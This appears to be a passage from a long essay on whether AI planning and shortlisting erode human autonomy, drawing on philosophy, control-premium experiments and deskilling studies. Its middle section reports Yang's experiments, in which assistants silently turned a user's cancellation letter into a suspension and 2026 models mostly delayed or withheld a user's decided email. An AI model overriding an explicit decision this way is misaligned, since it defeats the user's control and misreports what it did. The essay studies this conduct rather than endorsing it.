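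The example also suggests that some alternatives matter much more than others. A person can fast if she has one decent meal to refuse, and forty more dishes would not make her fast any more real. Similarly, Ana would lose little if the AI removed ten near-copies of her flat. But if it removed every flat by the sea, she could end up living in the centre without ever having chosen it over the sea.

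Sen separates the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to her well-being. A supporter of better plans can therefore admit that the shortlist reduces Ana's freedom and still deny that it makes her life worse. But Sen rules out the argument that Ana must be equally free because she chose the same flat.

*A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* (Dold and Lewis, 2023) explains that Sen's later work divides freedom into two aspects. The opportunity aspect concerns what a person can really achieve. The process aspect concerns how the choice comes about, including whether she was free to choose for herself and whether others interfered. For example, someone may want to speak for herself at a meeting even though a colleague would express her views better.

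The three flats could be an excellent opportunity for Ana, but it also matters who chose the filter. If she asked for no more than three flats, under a certain rent and within half an hour of the office, the AI carried out her decision. If the AI picked those limits itself, it made a decision she might have wanted to make, even if the three flats are the same either way.

A long list can also interfere with the process of choosing. Dold and Lewis disagree with the economist Robert Sugden that any expansion of a person's options promotes her interests. They point out that people may feel overwhelmed by the number of options or fail to notice a good one. They extend Sen's process aspect of freedom to include a person's ability to assess her options, so a shorter list can increase this kind of freedom. *Autonomy and Options* adds that some options tempt people away from plans that matter to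 them. For example, Ana might be glad not to see a penthouse that she could barely afford.

This gives the AI a reason to offer a shortlist but not to impose one. Dold and Lewis insist that the person herself must believe the larger set of options reduces her agency, even if an expert thinks she would cope better with fewer.

### When the other flats are only out of sight

In practice, the other 997 flats would usually stay on the market, and Ana could find them on a lettings site. The AI would then have nudged her, changing which flat she was likely to choose without reducing her options.

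Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudging, argues that some influence of this kind is inevitable. An employer can enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, or leave them out unless they opt in. It can also make them choose, but that is a form of pressure, and the wording or order of the answers might still affect the result. Similarly, any list of flats has to put one at the top. Sunstein therefore sees no point in objecting to arrangement itself. He asks whether its aims are legitimate and whether it is done openly and without manipulation.

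The philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that a choice can have a setting without anyone having designed it. Many old cities grew without a planner, and it would be odd to call their streets urban planning just because people live there. He adds that many choices can be presented in plenty of equivalent ways that lead to roughly the same results. Researchers have to work hard to find wordings that make a large difference, and experience can weaken the effect, as when practised traders stop overvaluing things they own.

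The comparison with old cities is less helpful for an AI's shortlist, because a shortlist always has a maker. Even so, Sunstein's argument doesn't justify steering. An assistant has to put the flats in some order, but it could sort them by rent, by distance or in an order that Ana picked, rather than in the order most likely to make her take a particular flat.

How much this matters depends on how strongly presentation affects people. Koralus cites a 2022 paper in which Maier and co-authors argue that no evidence for nudging remains after correcting for publication bias. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which makes the average published effect too large. Enoch assumes that nudges work when people use them well, but acknowledges the dispute. If the sceptics are right about nudges in general, putting salad at eye level does little to improve people's diets or to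 harm their autonomy.

Even if the average effect across many kinds of nudge is small, one kind could have a large effect. Defaults plausibly do, since some people stay in a pension plan simply because they never read the form. This doesn't require any subtle psychology, and Ana could likewise miss 997 flats simply because she never looks at them.

Koralus argues against Sunstein that ordinary nudges, such as a cafeteria's layout, have weak effects, so his warning about nudging by AI depends on AI steering people more effectively. He expects AI to influence many more decisions and to tailor each nudge to one person. Such nudges would be harder to challenge, because people who each see something different have no shared experience to complain about. Centrally set criteria for what AI recommends would also attract people who want to exploit them. Companies already try to get their clients mentioned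 in ChatGPT's answers, and a landlord could try the same with a listing.

He describes the result as a dilemma. Without AI, people may face more decisions than they can handle and fall behind others who use it. With AI, their own priorities may have less and less influence on where they end up, until they live by "autocomplete for life". Ana, for example, can either read 1,000 listings or accept somebody else's idea of a good flat.

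The dilemma is less severe when she can state her own criteria, as she can with rent and commuting time. It remains when she doesn't yet know what she wants, because the AI's first suggestions may shape the criteria she uses to judge the rest. Koralus proposes an AI that asks questions instead of steering people, but he accepts that they will need defaults for some decisions, since nobody can think through every decision.

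### Enoch on why a good nudge still costs something

Enoch tries to explain what is wrong with a nudge that, without coercion or deception, leads a person to a choice they approve of. He divides autonomy into sovereignty, which is having the final say, and non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. In his example, a man keeps kosher but has trouble resisting bacon. The cafeteria owner moves the bacon away from eye level, and the man doesn't take it. He could still have taken it, and not taking it fits his commitments, so the nudge seems to have reduced neither his sovereignty nor his non-alienation.

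Enoch answers that what is missing is the connection between the man being in charge and his choice fitting his commitments. If he had resisted the bacon himself, his choice would have fitted his commitments because he was in charge. But a good explanation of why he left it has to mention where the owner put it. Enoch compares this to an archer who shoots skilfully but hits the bullseye by a fluke, and so hasn't hit it through skill.

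Suppose the AI knows that Ana wants her parents to visit. It could tell her that one flat has a spare room, and if she took it for that reason, her own wish would explain the choice. It could instead put that flat at the top of the list because people tend to take the top one. If she then took it, she would get the same spare room, but the AI's ordering would explain much of her choice.

A difficulty for this account is that every choice has many causes. A kind word from a colleague might have helped the man resist, and Enoch agrees with Sunstein that no placement of the bacon is a natural baseline for measuring interference. He therefore relies on which causes a good explanation would mention, and people can disagree about that. He also holds that autonomy comes in degrees and that a nudge that reduces it may still be permissible.

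Supporters of better plans can also use Enoch's archer example. Enoch thinks it would be fetishistic for an archer to accept a lower chance of hitting the target to make a hit more fully his own achievement. If the same is true of choosing where to live, Ana shouldn't accept a worse flat just to have found it unaided. Someone who values authorship for its own sake has to reject the comparison, perhaps because an archer wants only to hit the target, while a person choosing a home is also deciding which goals to pursue.

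### What approval protects

Most current assistants need their users' approval, which gives users a veto, but a veto over a whole plan protects them less than it seems to. Suppose Ana values staying in her town at 50 and the best possible plan for moving at 100, and she accepts any plan better than staying. She would approve a plan worth 60. Her veto guarantees only that she does better than 50, and how much better depends on the AI. She gains much more control if she can change the employer, the flat and the moving date separately.

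Even a veto over a short document works only if people notice what it contains. Yang (2026) tested this in *When History Overrides Intent* with 360 adults in the United States. In an imaginary scenario, each had put $10,000 into a start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to others. The lead investor then withdrew $6,000. All the participants chose to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

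For 60 participants, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter they had asked for, and 53 of them sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. The screen showed the full letter but did not mark the change. Participants could send it, ask for changes or hold it back. Forty-five sent the suspension letter, seven had it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing.

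These participants also noticed little unusual about the assistant. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much it had questioned their decision at 2.57 on average, compared with 2.52 in the group whose assistant followed instructions.

Some of the 45 may have read the letter and preferred it, since 34 of them said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment. Even among participants who received the right letter, 26 of 60 ended up wanting a suspension, so wavering was common anyway. The other 11 of the 45 still said they wanted to cancel, although they had just approved a letter that did something else. Approval therefore failed for at least 18% of the group, and for as many as 75% if none of the 34 knowingly changed their minds. Yang asked about intentions only after people had sent the letter, so the experiment can't narrow that range.

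The money was imaginary, the assistant followed a script, and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves. If they asked only for a change of tone, the new version kept the suspension. People might read more carefully when their own job or home is at stake, though Ana's plan would also be much longer than a letter.

Participants more often got their instruction carried out when the assistant disagreed openly. In four other groups, before drafting anything, the assistant challenged the decision or asked whether participants wanted its opinion. Only 47% to 61% of these participants sent a letter, but every letter was a cancellation. Asking permission to comment reduced sending about as much as open resistance did. An assistant that always pauses to check may therefore leave people in control of what they send but make them less likely to send anything.

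Yang also tested whether real AI models make such changes, using six available earlier in 2026. In one test, a simulated founder spent ten turns discussing whether to take a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. In 36, the email announced a pause or delay instead, and in 45 the model withheld the email.

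In a separate test about a dismissed employee, five of the models received similar requests with no earlier conversation, and they wrote all 130 messages. The problems appeared when a request conflicted with what the user had said before. This matters for Ana because her assistant has years of her messages and may have a firm prediction of what she wants when she changes her mind.

### How to test whether approval is control

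It is hard to tell from approval rates alone whether people read an agent's plans before approving them. Suppose 2% of the plans contradict what the user wants. A careful user will approve 98% of them, and a user who reads nothing will approve 100%. Measuring reading time would help distinguish the two, but a person can look at a page for a minute and still miss an important sentence.

A better measure is the rate at which people catch plans that contradict their stated aims. Researchers could ask people to write down what they want, plant contradictions in some of the plans, and count how many people object before approving. They would need to ask people what they intend both just before and after approval, to separate those who missed a change from those who welcomed it. They would also need to count objections to plans without contradictions, because a person who rejects every plan would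 otherwise get a perfect score.

If people caught nearly all the serious contradictions, approval would give them real control over whether a plan serves the aims they wrote down. If they did no better than Yang's participants, their control would depend mostly on the assistant pointing out where it had departed from those aims. Results might differ between a one-page letter and a forty-step plan, so a good score on one would be weak evidence about the other.

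Catch rates measure only what people notice in a plan, and Ana also needs to know what the AI left out. She could ask to see some of the rejected flats, picked at random. If she would prefer 5% of them to anything on her shortlist, she would find at least one of those about 40% of the time by looking at ten flats, and about 79% of the time by looking at thirty. If only one of the 997 was better, she would find it in a sample of ten about 1% of the time.

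In the original example, this check would never find a better flat, because the one she would have chosen is already on her shortlist. That would satisfy someone who cares only about getting the best option, but Sen would still say that choosing it from three flats differs from choosing it from 1,000.

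## Whether people want to decide for themselves

Someone who values deciding for its own sake should sometimes accept a worse result in order to decide. Economists call this sacrifice a control premium. It is hard to measure because a person who keeps a decision rather than delegating it may believe she will decide better. Researchers have to measure what she expects from her own choice and from the delegate's, or design the experiment so that skill doesn't affect the result.

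### Paying to keep a decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports an experiment, mostly with students in Zurich, in which success did not depend on skill. Each of 69 "principals" could run a project or hand it to an "agent", another participant. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions of it and picked an effort level, which was the percentage chance of success. Higher levels cost more. Since principals who kept the project set the odds directly, they could not be overconfident about their ability to succeed.

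Each principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the project. In one of the ten games, a principal who kept the project and chose well could expect 136 points. She could expect the same if the agent ran the version he preferred at 40% effort, so a principal who cared only about average winnings would name 40%. A principal who named 60% would be refusing anything worth less than 154 points to keep a project worth 136, which means that deciding for herself was worth 18 points to her.

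Principals might also have been reluctant to hand over the project because they disliked risk or cared what the agent earned. Bartling and colleagues therefore showed each principal the same gambles again, without saying where they came from, and asked what sure payment she would take instead of each one. Her choices in the game had implied that keeping the project and handing it over were equally good to her. Outside the game, principals valued the gambles from handing over 16.7% more on average, so the right to decide must have made up the difference. Of the principals, 83% placed a positive value on the right and 16% a negative value.

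When Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs, the value people placed on deciding for themselves roughly doubled too, so it was not a small fixed amount that would be negligible next to a salary or the price of a house. People also valued deciding more when the agent's interests were close to their own. This suggests that people like Ana, whose AI has no interests that conflict with hers, may still want to decide for themselves.

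However, the right to decide in this game included power over another person's earnings, and wanting that power is different from wanting to author one's own life. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) removed that power. Their participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and the bet did not affect the partner's pay.

Skill mattered in the quiz, so Owens and colleagues first asked people to estimate the chance that they, or their partner, would get each question right. Their 2012 draft describes 108 participants at the University of Delaware, 86 of whom gave estimates. Those 86 saw each question for 15 seconds and were paid under a scheme that rewarded honest estimates. They learned about the bets only afterwards, and then saw their own estimates but not the questions. Someone who gave her partner a 60% chance and herself 55%,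 and still bet $20 on herself, knowingly gave up a dollar on average.

According to the published results, participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions. If they had wanted only money, they would have done so in 56.4%, given their own estimates. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

People vary widely around that average. In the draft, which reports a smaller gap overall, 69 participants made choices that followed a consistent rule. On its stricter count, 45 of them never gave up expected money for control, 18 did, and six gave it up to avoid control. When the two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, nearly everyone took the better bet. Many people seem to want control, but only if it costs them little expected money.

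Betting on oneself also involves no planning. In the terms used for Ana, these participants paid for dependence, because they wanted their earnings to depend on what they did. So the result gives more support to people who care about control than to people who care about authorship.

### Handing over to an algorithm

In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), participants knew that the delegate was a computer algorithm. The experiment took place in London, and the analysis included 50 of the 54 participants. In each round, they chose between two coloured shapes. The correct shape won them £10 in some rounds and saved them from losing £10 in others. It was picked at random, so participants were right half the time on average, however hard they thought.

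After 120 practice rounds, participants could pay an algorithm to choose for them. Each round offered a different algorithm and showed its success rate and fee. A participant's own guess was worth £5 on average, while an algorithm that was right 90% of the time was worth about £7 after its £2 fee. Using the algorithm was the better choice in half the rounds, but participants used it in only 29%. When the algorithm was the better choice, they still chose for themselves nearly half the time. When their own guess was the better choice, they used the algorithm only about 5% of the time.

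Participants were as likely to delegate as to choose for themselves only when the algorithm was worth £8.15, so they were giving up a premium of £3.15 to choose. To allow for overconfidence, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked people how often they thought they had picked the right shape, and the average answer was 57%. Taking each person's answer into account reduced the premium from £3.15 to £2.50 for gains and from £4.18 to £3.53 for losses. Overconfidence explained about a fifth of the premium for gains and a sixth for losses. Participants also judged fairly accurately how well they had delegated, which suggests they knew that keeping control cost them money.

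This correction may be too small. A person who thinks she is right 57% of the time overall may still feel sure about the pair of shapes in front of her. Participants saw no results in these rounds, which might have corrected such hunches. She might also doubt the success rate shown on the screen.

The task is an odd one for defenders of authorship to rely on, because it gave people nothing to observe, foresee or weigh, and so didn't call for any of the faculties that Mill listed. The choice of a shape didn't affect anyone's life either, yet people still paid to make it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that what we choose for ourselves usually suits us better and teaches us more, so we come to value choosing even when it does neither. If so, a defender of better plans could treat this willingness to pay as a useful habit that people apply too widely.

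### When the delegate is a current AI system

Two studies from 2026 suggest that people still want control when the delegate is a more capable AI, but neither measures how much that control is worth to them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) offered people AI help with a negotiation in several forms, including an advisor and a delegate that acted for them. Users preferred the advisor, although it required more thought and was not the form that performed best. One explained, "I still have full control." The study interprets this as a control premium, but it also gives another possible explanation. The instructions deliberately left out how well the AI performed, so users may have kept control because they didn't know how good the delegate was. The London experiment avoided this problem by displaying each algorithm's success rate.

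*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 adults in the United States about 45 everyday and work scenarios. Many were willing to let an AI do much of a task as long as a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. People wanted less automation where they worried about losing personal fulfilment, and more where they expected to save money. Respondents didn't have to give up time or money to keep control, so someone who says she wants the final decision on her holiday may change her mind if keeping it takes an evening or adds £200 to the price.

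### Self-determination theory

Self-determination theory, associated above all with the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, offers an explanation for why people might want to decide for themselves. It holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs (autonomy, competence and close relationships) and that meeting them helps people to thrive. *A Self-Determination Theory account of Self-Authorship* (Arvanitis and Kalliris, 2017) uses the theory to give psychological content to Raz's idea of being the author of one's life.

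In this theory, autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, having a choice, and being the origin of what one does. A person need not have thought of the activity herself, because she can gradually take on someone else's goal until it fits with the rest of her values. As Arvanitis and Kalliris put it, "Self-authorship is not independence." Ana could therefore meet her need for autonomy in version 2 by making the AI's plan her own. On this point the theory is closer to the view that endorsement is enough, although it is often cited in favour of letting people decide.

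The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. In a 1971 experiment, Deci found that rewarding people for playing with a puzzle reduced their motivation to play with it, and later research found similar effects from threats, deadlines and surveillance. This is good evidence that outside pressure can spoil an activity people enjoy. Ryan and Connell found in 1989 that people who acted on goals they accepted enjoyed life more, while those driven by guilt or a need for approval were more anxious. These associations don't show whether feeling self-directed makes people happier or happy people feel more self-directed. Researchers also measure autonomy by how it feels, so they could not detect what happens to Ana in version 4, because she would report a month of free and willing choice.

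### What people ask Claude to decide

Experimenters can make people choose between keeping a decision and giving it up, but in ordinary life people also look for someone to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

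They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Anthropic illustrates this with someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give her false ideas about which other jobs would suit her. It might lead her to put titles and pay above the creative work she cares about more. Or she might send, unchanged, a cover letter Claude wrote that leaves out what drives her.

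It is seldom possible to tell from a conversation what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. A small Claude model first removed conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be an issue, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential of each kind. It also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

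| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Rate of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI, across different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

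The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, which is why signs of harmful action could be slightly more common than severe potential for it. Mild potential was far more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 10,000 as severe for action distortion, those mistakes would make up 60% of the severe cases it reported.

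The differences between topics are more trustworthy because they are large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, the most common topic. People were therefore most likely to hand over their judgement on the personal matters that defenders of authorship most want them to decide for themselves.

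In conversations with potential for action distortion, Claude most often supplied a complete script. Some users asked it what to say to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It gave them the exact words and emojis, told them how many hours to wait before replying, and estimated their chances. They sent each message with little or no change and came back for the next one.

Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written or coached. In a group of about 50 cases, users had sent such messages to partners, former partners and relatives, and many said afterwards that they should have trusted their own intuition, or that "it wasn't me". (An AI model summarised the conversations to protect users' privacy, so these may not be their exact words.) "It wasn't me" is a complaint about authorship, which a better-written message might not resolve. But many of the messages also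 led to quarrels or rejection, so some of the regret may have been about the outcome. Users whose messages worked had less reason to come back and complain, so we can't tell how many of them minded too.

### Approval, regret and the wish to defer

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given users fewer plain failures to report, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those they rated.

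Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. Sharma and colleagues allow two readings. Momentary approval may be a poor guide for training AI, since developers who use it may teach a model to please users in ways the users later regret. Or people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case the ratings reflect what they really want.

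Sharma and colleagues tested part of the first reading. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which scores responses by how much people would like them. The team wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement, then used a preference model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses to each. The selected responses took over the user's judgement about as often as responses chosen without the model, so in this test, training for approval would neither have caused nor cured the problem.

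Users' regret also seems to support the first reading. When users showed signs of having acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts and being worse off for it, their ratings were below average. But Sharma and colleagues identified many of these cases by the users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. Someone who sent a script and was delighted with the result would not have been in this group. The above-average ratings from people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs are a better reason to distrust approval, because these people were satisfied with conversations that seem to have misled them.

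Users asked for this help, which supports the second reading. They wrote "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and seldom objected to the answer. But people can ask to be told what to do because they are desperate, without generally wishing to defer. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common the more vulnerable the user seemed. The two readings are compatible, since a person may truly want to hand over a decision on a bad night and still regret it a month later.

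The study also covers only one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over time or count how many people are affected. Its definition of disempowerment deliberately leaves out deference and lost skills unless they distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Ana could let Claude plan her whole life and not count as disempowered if she understood her situation and the plans fitted her values. The study is therefore mostly about whether people's choices are true to them, and only indirectly about whether they make those choices themselves.

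### Keeping the last word

People who pay to choose between random shapes seem unlike people who ask a machine how to end a relationship. This may partly be because people differ in how much they value control, since most participants in the quiz experiment would pay nothing for it. Picking a shape also takes only a second, while writing a difficult message to one's mother can take all evening, so someone who values deciding might still prefer to be spared the effort.

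Participants who delegated in London or Zurich could not veto the delegate's choice, whereas Claude's users could, because nothing happened until they pressed "send". Claude's users handed over the composing but kept the final say, an arrangement that many people in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* said they wanted. These findings suggest that people care more about having the final say than about working out the plan themselves.

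If so, most people would be content with version 2, in which Ana approves a plan that the AI wrote, but would object to version 3, in which the AI accepts the job without asking her. That would weaken any argument for authorship based on what people want. Having the final say can also protect people less than they expect. For example, Yang's participants approved a letter that suspended an investment they had decided to cancel.

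### Separating the wish to decide from its value

The control premium measures how much people will give up to decide for themselves, but it can't establish whether Ana would be worse off for not deciding. People can want things that harm them, as smokers do when they pay for cigarettes, and many avoid exercise that would do them good. To test whether not deciding makes people worse off, researchers would have to measure how much people want to decide and then let only some of them decide, regardless of how much they wanted to.

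Researchers could recruit people who are about to choose a year-long evening course and have an AI predict each person's choice. Everyone would first say how much of a cash payment they would give up to choose for themselves. These offers would be binding for one person in ten, which gives everybody a reason to answer honestly. For the rest, a coin toss would decide whether they chose their own course or got the one the AI predicted. The predictions would have to be right nearly every time, or the people denied a choice would also end up with worse courses. After a year, researchers would compare how many people in each group had stuck with the course, how much they had gained from it, and whether they felt it was their own. They would need about 400 people in each group to detect a modest difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, and several times as many to test whether that difference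 varied between people who offered a lot and people who offered little.

If people did worse without a choice even when they had offered nothing for it, deciding would be good even for people who don't want to do it, much as Mill believed. If only those who had offered a lot did worse, authorship would look more like golf in Bostrom's solved world, valuable to people who have taken it up as a goal. If nobody did worse, people would be paying the premium for something they want but that does them no measurable good. Mill could still defend deciding in that case, because he didn't use contentment as his test.

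## Whether following AI plans weakens the ability to make one's own

Someone who values authorship only as a means to good results has no reason to object to Ana's AI while its plans are good. But Ana would need to plan for herself if the AI failed or changed owners, and she may need the same ability to recognise a bad plan. If following the AI's plans weakens that ability, even a good plan does harm that appears only later. A young person could also never develop the ability, because the AI did the work she would have learned from.

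### Following a route and choosing one

Turn-by-turn navigation is the most literal case of following a plan. In *Rethinking GPS navigation* (2021), Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues sent 53 Microsoft employees and interns to find five places on the company's campus. Some, chosen at random, followed spoken directions. The others chose their own way towards a sound that seemed to come from the destination. Both groups walked about the same distance.

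Everyone then pointed towards the five places. Newcomers who had chosen their own way were off by 17 degrees on average, compared with 37 degrees for those who had followed directions. Among people who already knew the campus, the method made little difference. Only 24 participants were newcomers, and Clemenson and colleagues calculated that they needed about 80 people in all. The sound also told listeners the direction of each place, which is what the pointing test measured, so better information may explain part of the advantage.

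Bakdash and co-authors separated choosing a route from steering in a virtual environment. According to *Effects of Enactment in Episodic Memory*, young adults who chose the route without steering learned the layout about as well as those who did both, while those who only steered did much worse. In *Active navigation enhances children's spatial but not episodic memory*, children who controlled their route remembered distances better than children who had no control, but were no better at remembering the number of corners.

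Brain scans suggest that people following instructions don't call the alternatives to mind. For *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) taught 24 people the streets of Soho in London and then showed them films of walks there. On some walks the participants chose the direction at each junction, and on others the researchers told them which button to press. When a new street offered more or fewer ways onward, activity in part of the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, changed to match, but only on the walks where participants chose. Ana may similarly read the plan in version 2 without thinking about the cities it leaves out.

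The way an app gives its instructions may matter less than who picks the route. *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026) compared turn-by-turn directions with a plain line on a map among 195 students. The app chose the route in both cases, and the study found no significant difference in how well the students could draw it afterwards. But who picks the route can't be the whole explanation. In *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* (Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant, 2019), 64 people in Zurich followed a set route and then had to find their way back unaided. Those whose device had done more to locate them and direct their attention made more mistakes on the way back.

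### Years of satellite navigation

These experiments measure what people learn about one place on one day. They don't test whether years of following directions make someone worse at learning new places, and the evidence for that long-term effect is weaker.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes. Those with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on several measures (correlations of around −0.2) and no differently on others. Thirteen of the drivers returned three years later, and those who had used GPS more since the first test had declined more on some measures, including drawing a map of a maze from memory.

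Dahmani and Bohbot argue that being a poor navigator does not lead people to use GPS more, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But drivers who rated themselves highly did worse on one of the two mazes, so these ratings are a poor guide to who was a weak navigator to begin with.

Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of one's surroundings, which would account for about 3% of the variation between people, and at −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction. For wayfinding, which includes planning a route, the correlation was 0.07 and could easily have been zero. Miola and colleagues judged 69% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated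 with spatial navigation*, found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation performance. People do seem to learn less about a place when they follow directions, but there is little sign that following directions damages their ability to plan a route.

### Taking the AI away

Experiments on AI often use the same design as the Zurich study, in which people get help and then have to manage without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some without AI.

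*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pupils did 48% better in practice with the ordinary AI tutor and 127% better with the protective one. When the researchers removed the AI, pupils who had used the ordinary tutor did 17% worse than those who had never had an AI tutor. This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from one school and one subject. The pupils were also still learning the material, so the result shows that they learned less, not that they lost an ability they already had.

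*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with adults in the United States. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with access to GPT-5 and some without. Those with access then lost it without warning, and everyone was given three more questions to answer alone. Participants could skip any question, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

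| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after AI help | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with an earlier test of ability | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row overstates the effect because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, where weak participants could get their answers from GPT-5. The second experiment fixed this by testing ability beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

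The participants who used AI had probably missed some practice or come to find unaided work more tiresome, since nobody forgets how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Finding unaided work tiresome matters more for planning a life, which involves a lot of tiresome work with no quick answer. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect might have faded by the next day. People may also give up less easily on a decision about their own job than on a fractions problem.

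Liu and colleagues also mention Shen and Tamkin's *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026) as earlier, small-sample work on the same concern. It was a randomised study from Anthropic of people learning a programming library with AI help, so even a large effect would be stronger evidence about learning a tool than about deciding what to do with it.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose judgement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The study covered more than 1,400 procedures in Poland, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025). Before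 AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Some months after it became routine, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without it.

HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives the drop a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The link remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, so the drop might instead reflect changes in workload over those months or in which patients doctors chose to examine without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

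Spotting a growth takes judgement, but it doesn't require choosing aims. Ana has to decide what counts as a good outcome and also recognise one.

The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026) come closer to Ana's situation. People who saw AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to overrule the AI, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people without advice. Ana might need several weeks of not knowing whether to go, so that she can work out how much she minds leaving her parents. An early recommendation could cut those weeks short. However, the experiments tested people who had the advice in front of them, so they show how advice influences a judgement but not whether the person's own judgement gets worse.

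### Whether a lost skill is lost agency

Hardly anyone can still take a square root by hand, and few people have less control over their lives as a result. A good tool may give a person more agency than a good skill would. Sharma and colleagues didn't count losing a skill as disempowerment in itself.

Suppose Ana decides well 70% of the time on her own and 90% of the time with the AI, and that years of relying on it reduce her unaided rate to 50%. If the AI is available for more than half of her decisions, she still decides well more often than if she had never used it. For someone who values deciding only for its results, even a severe loss of skill can be worth accepting.

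The calculation assumes that she needs her skill only when the AI is absent, but she may also need it to check the AI's plans. If she could once spot and correct half of its mistakes, the two of them together decided well 95% of the time. Without her checks, that falls to 90%. The loss is small while the AI stays as good as it was. It could become very large if the AI got worse or began to serve someone else, because she would have lost the ability to notice. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that professionals need their expertise to supervise an AI, and that relying on the AI may erode it. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Lange makes a similar point about expertise in general.

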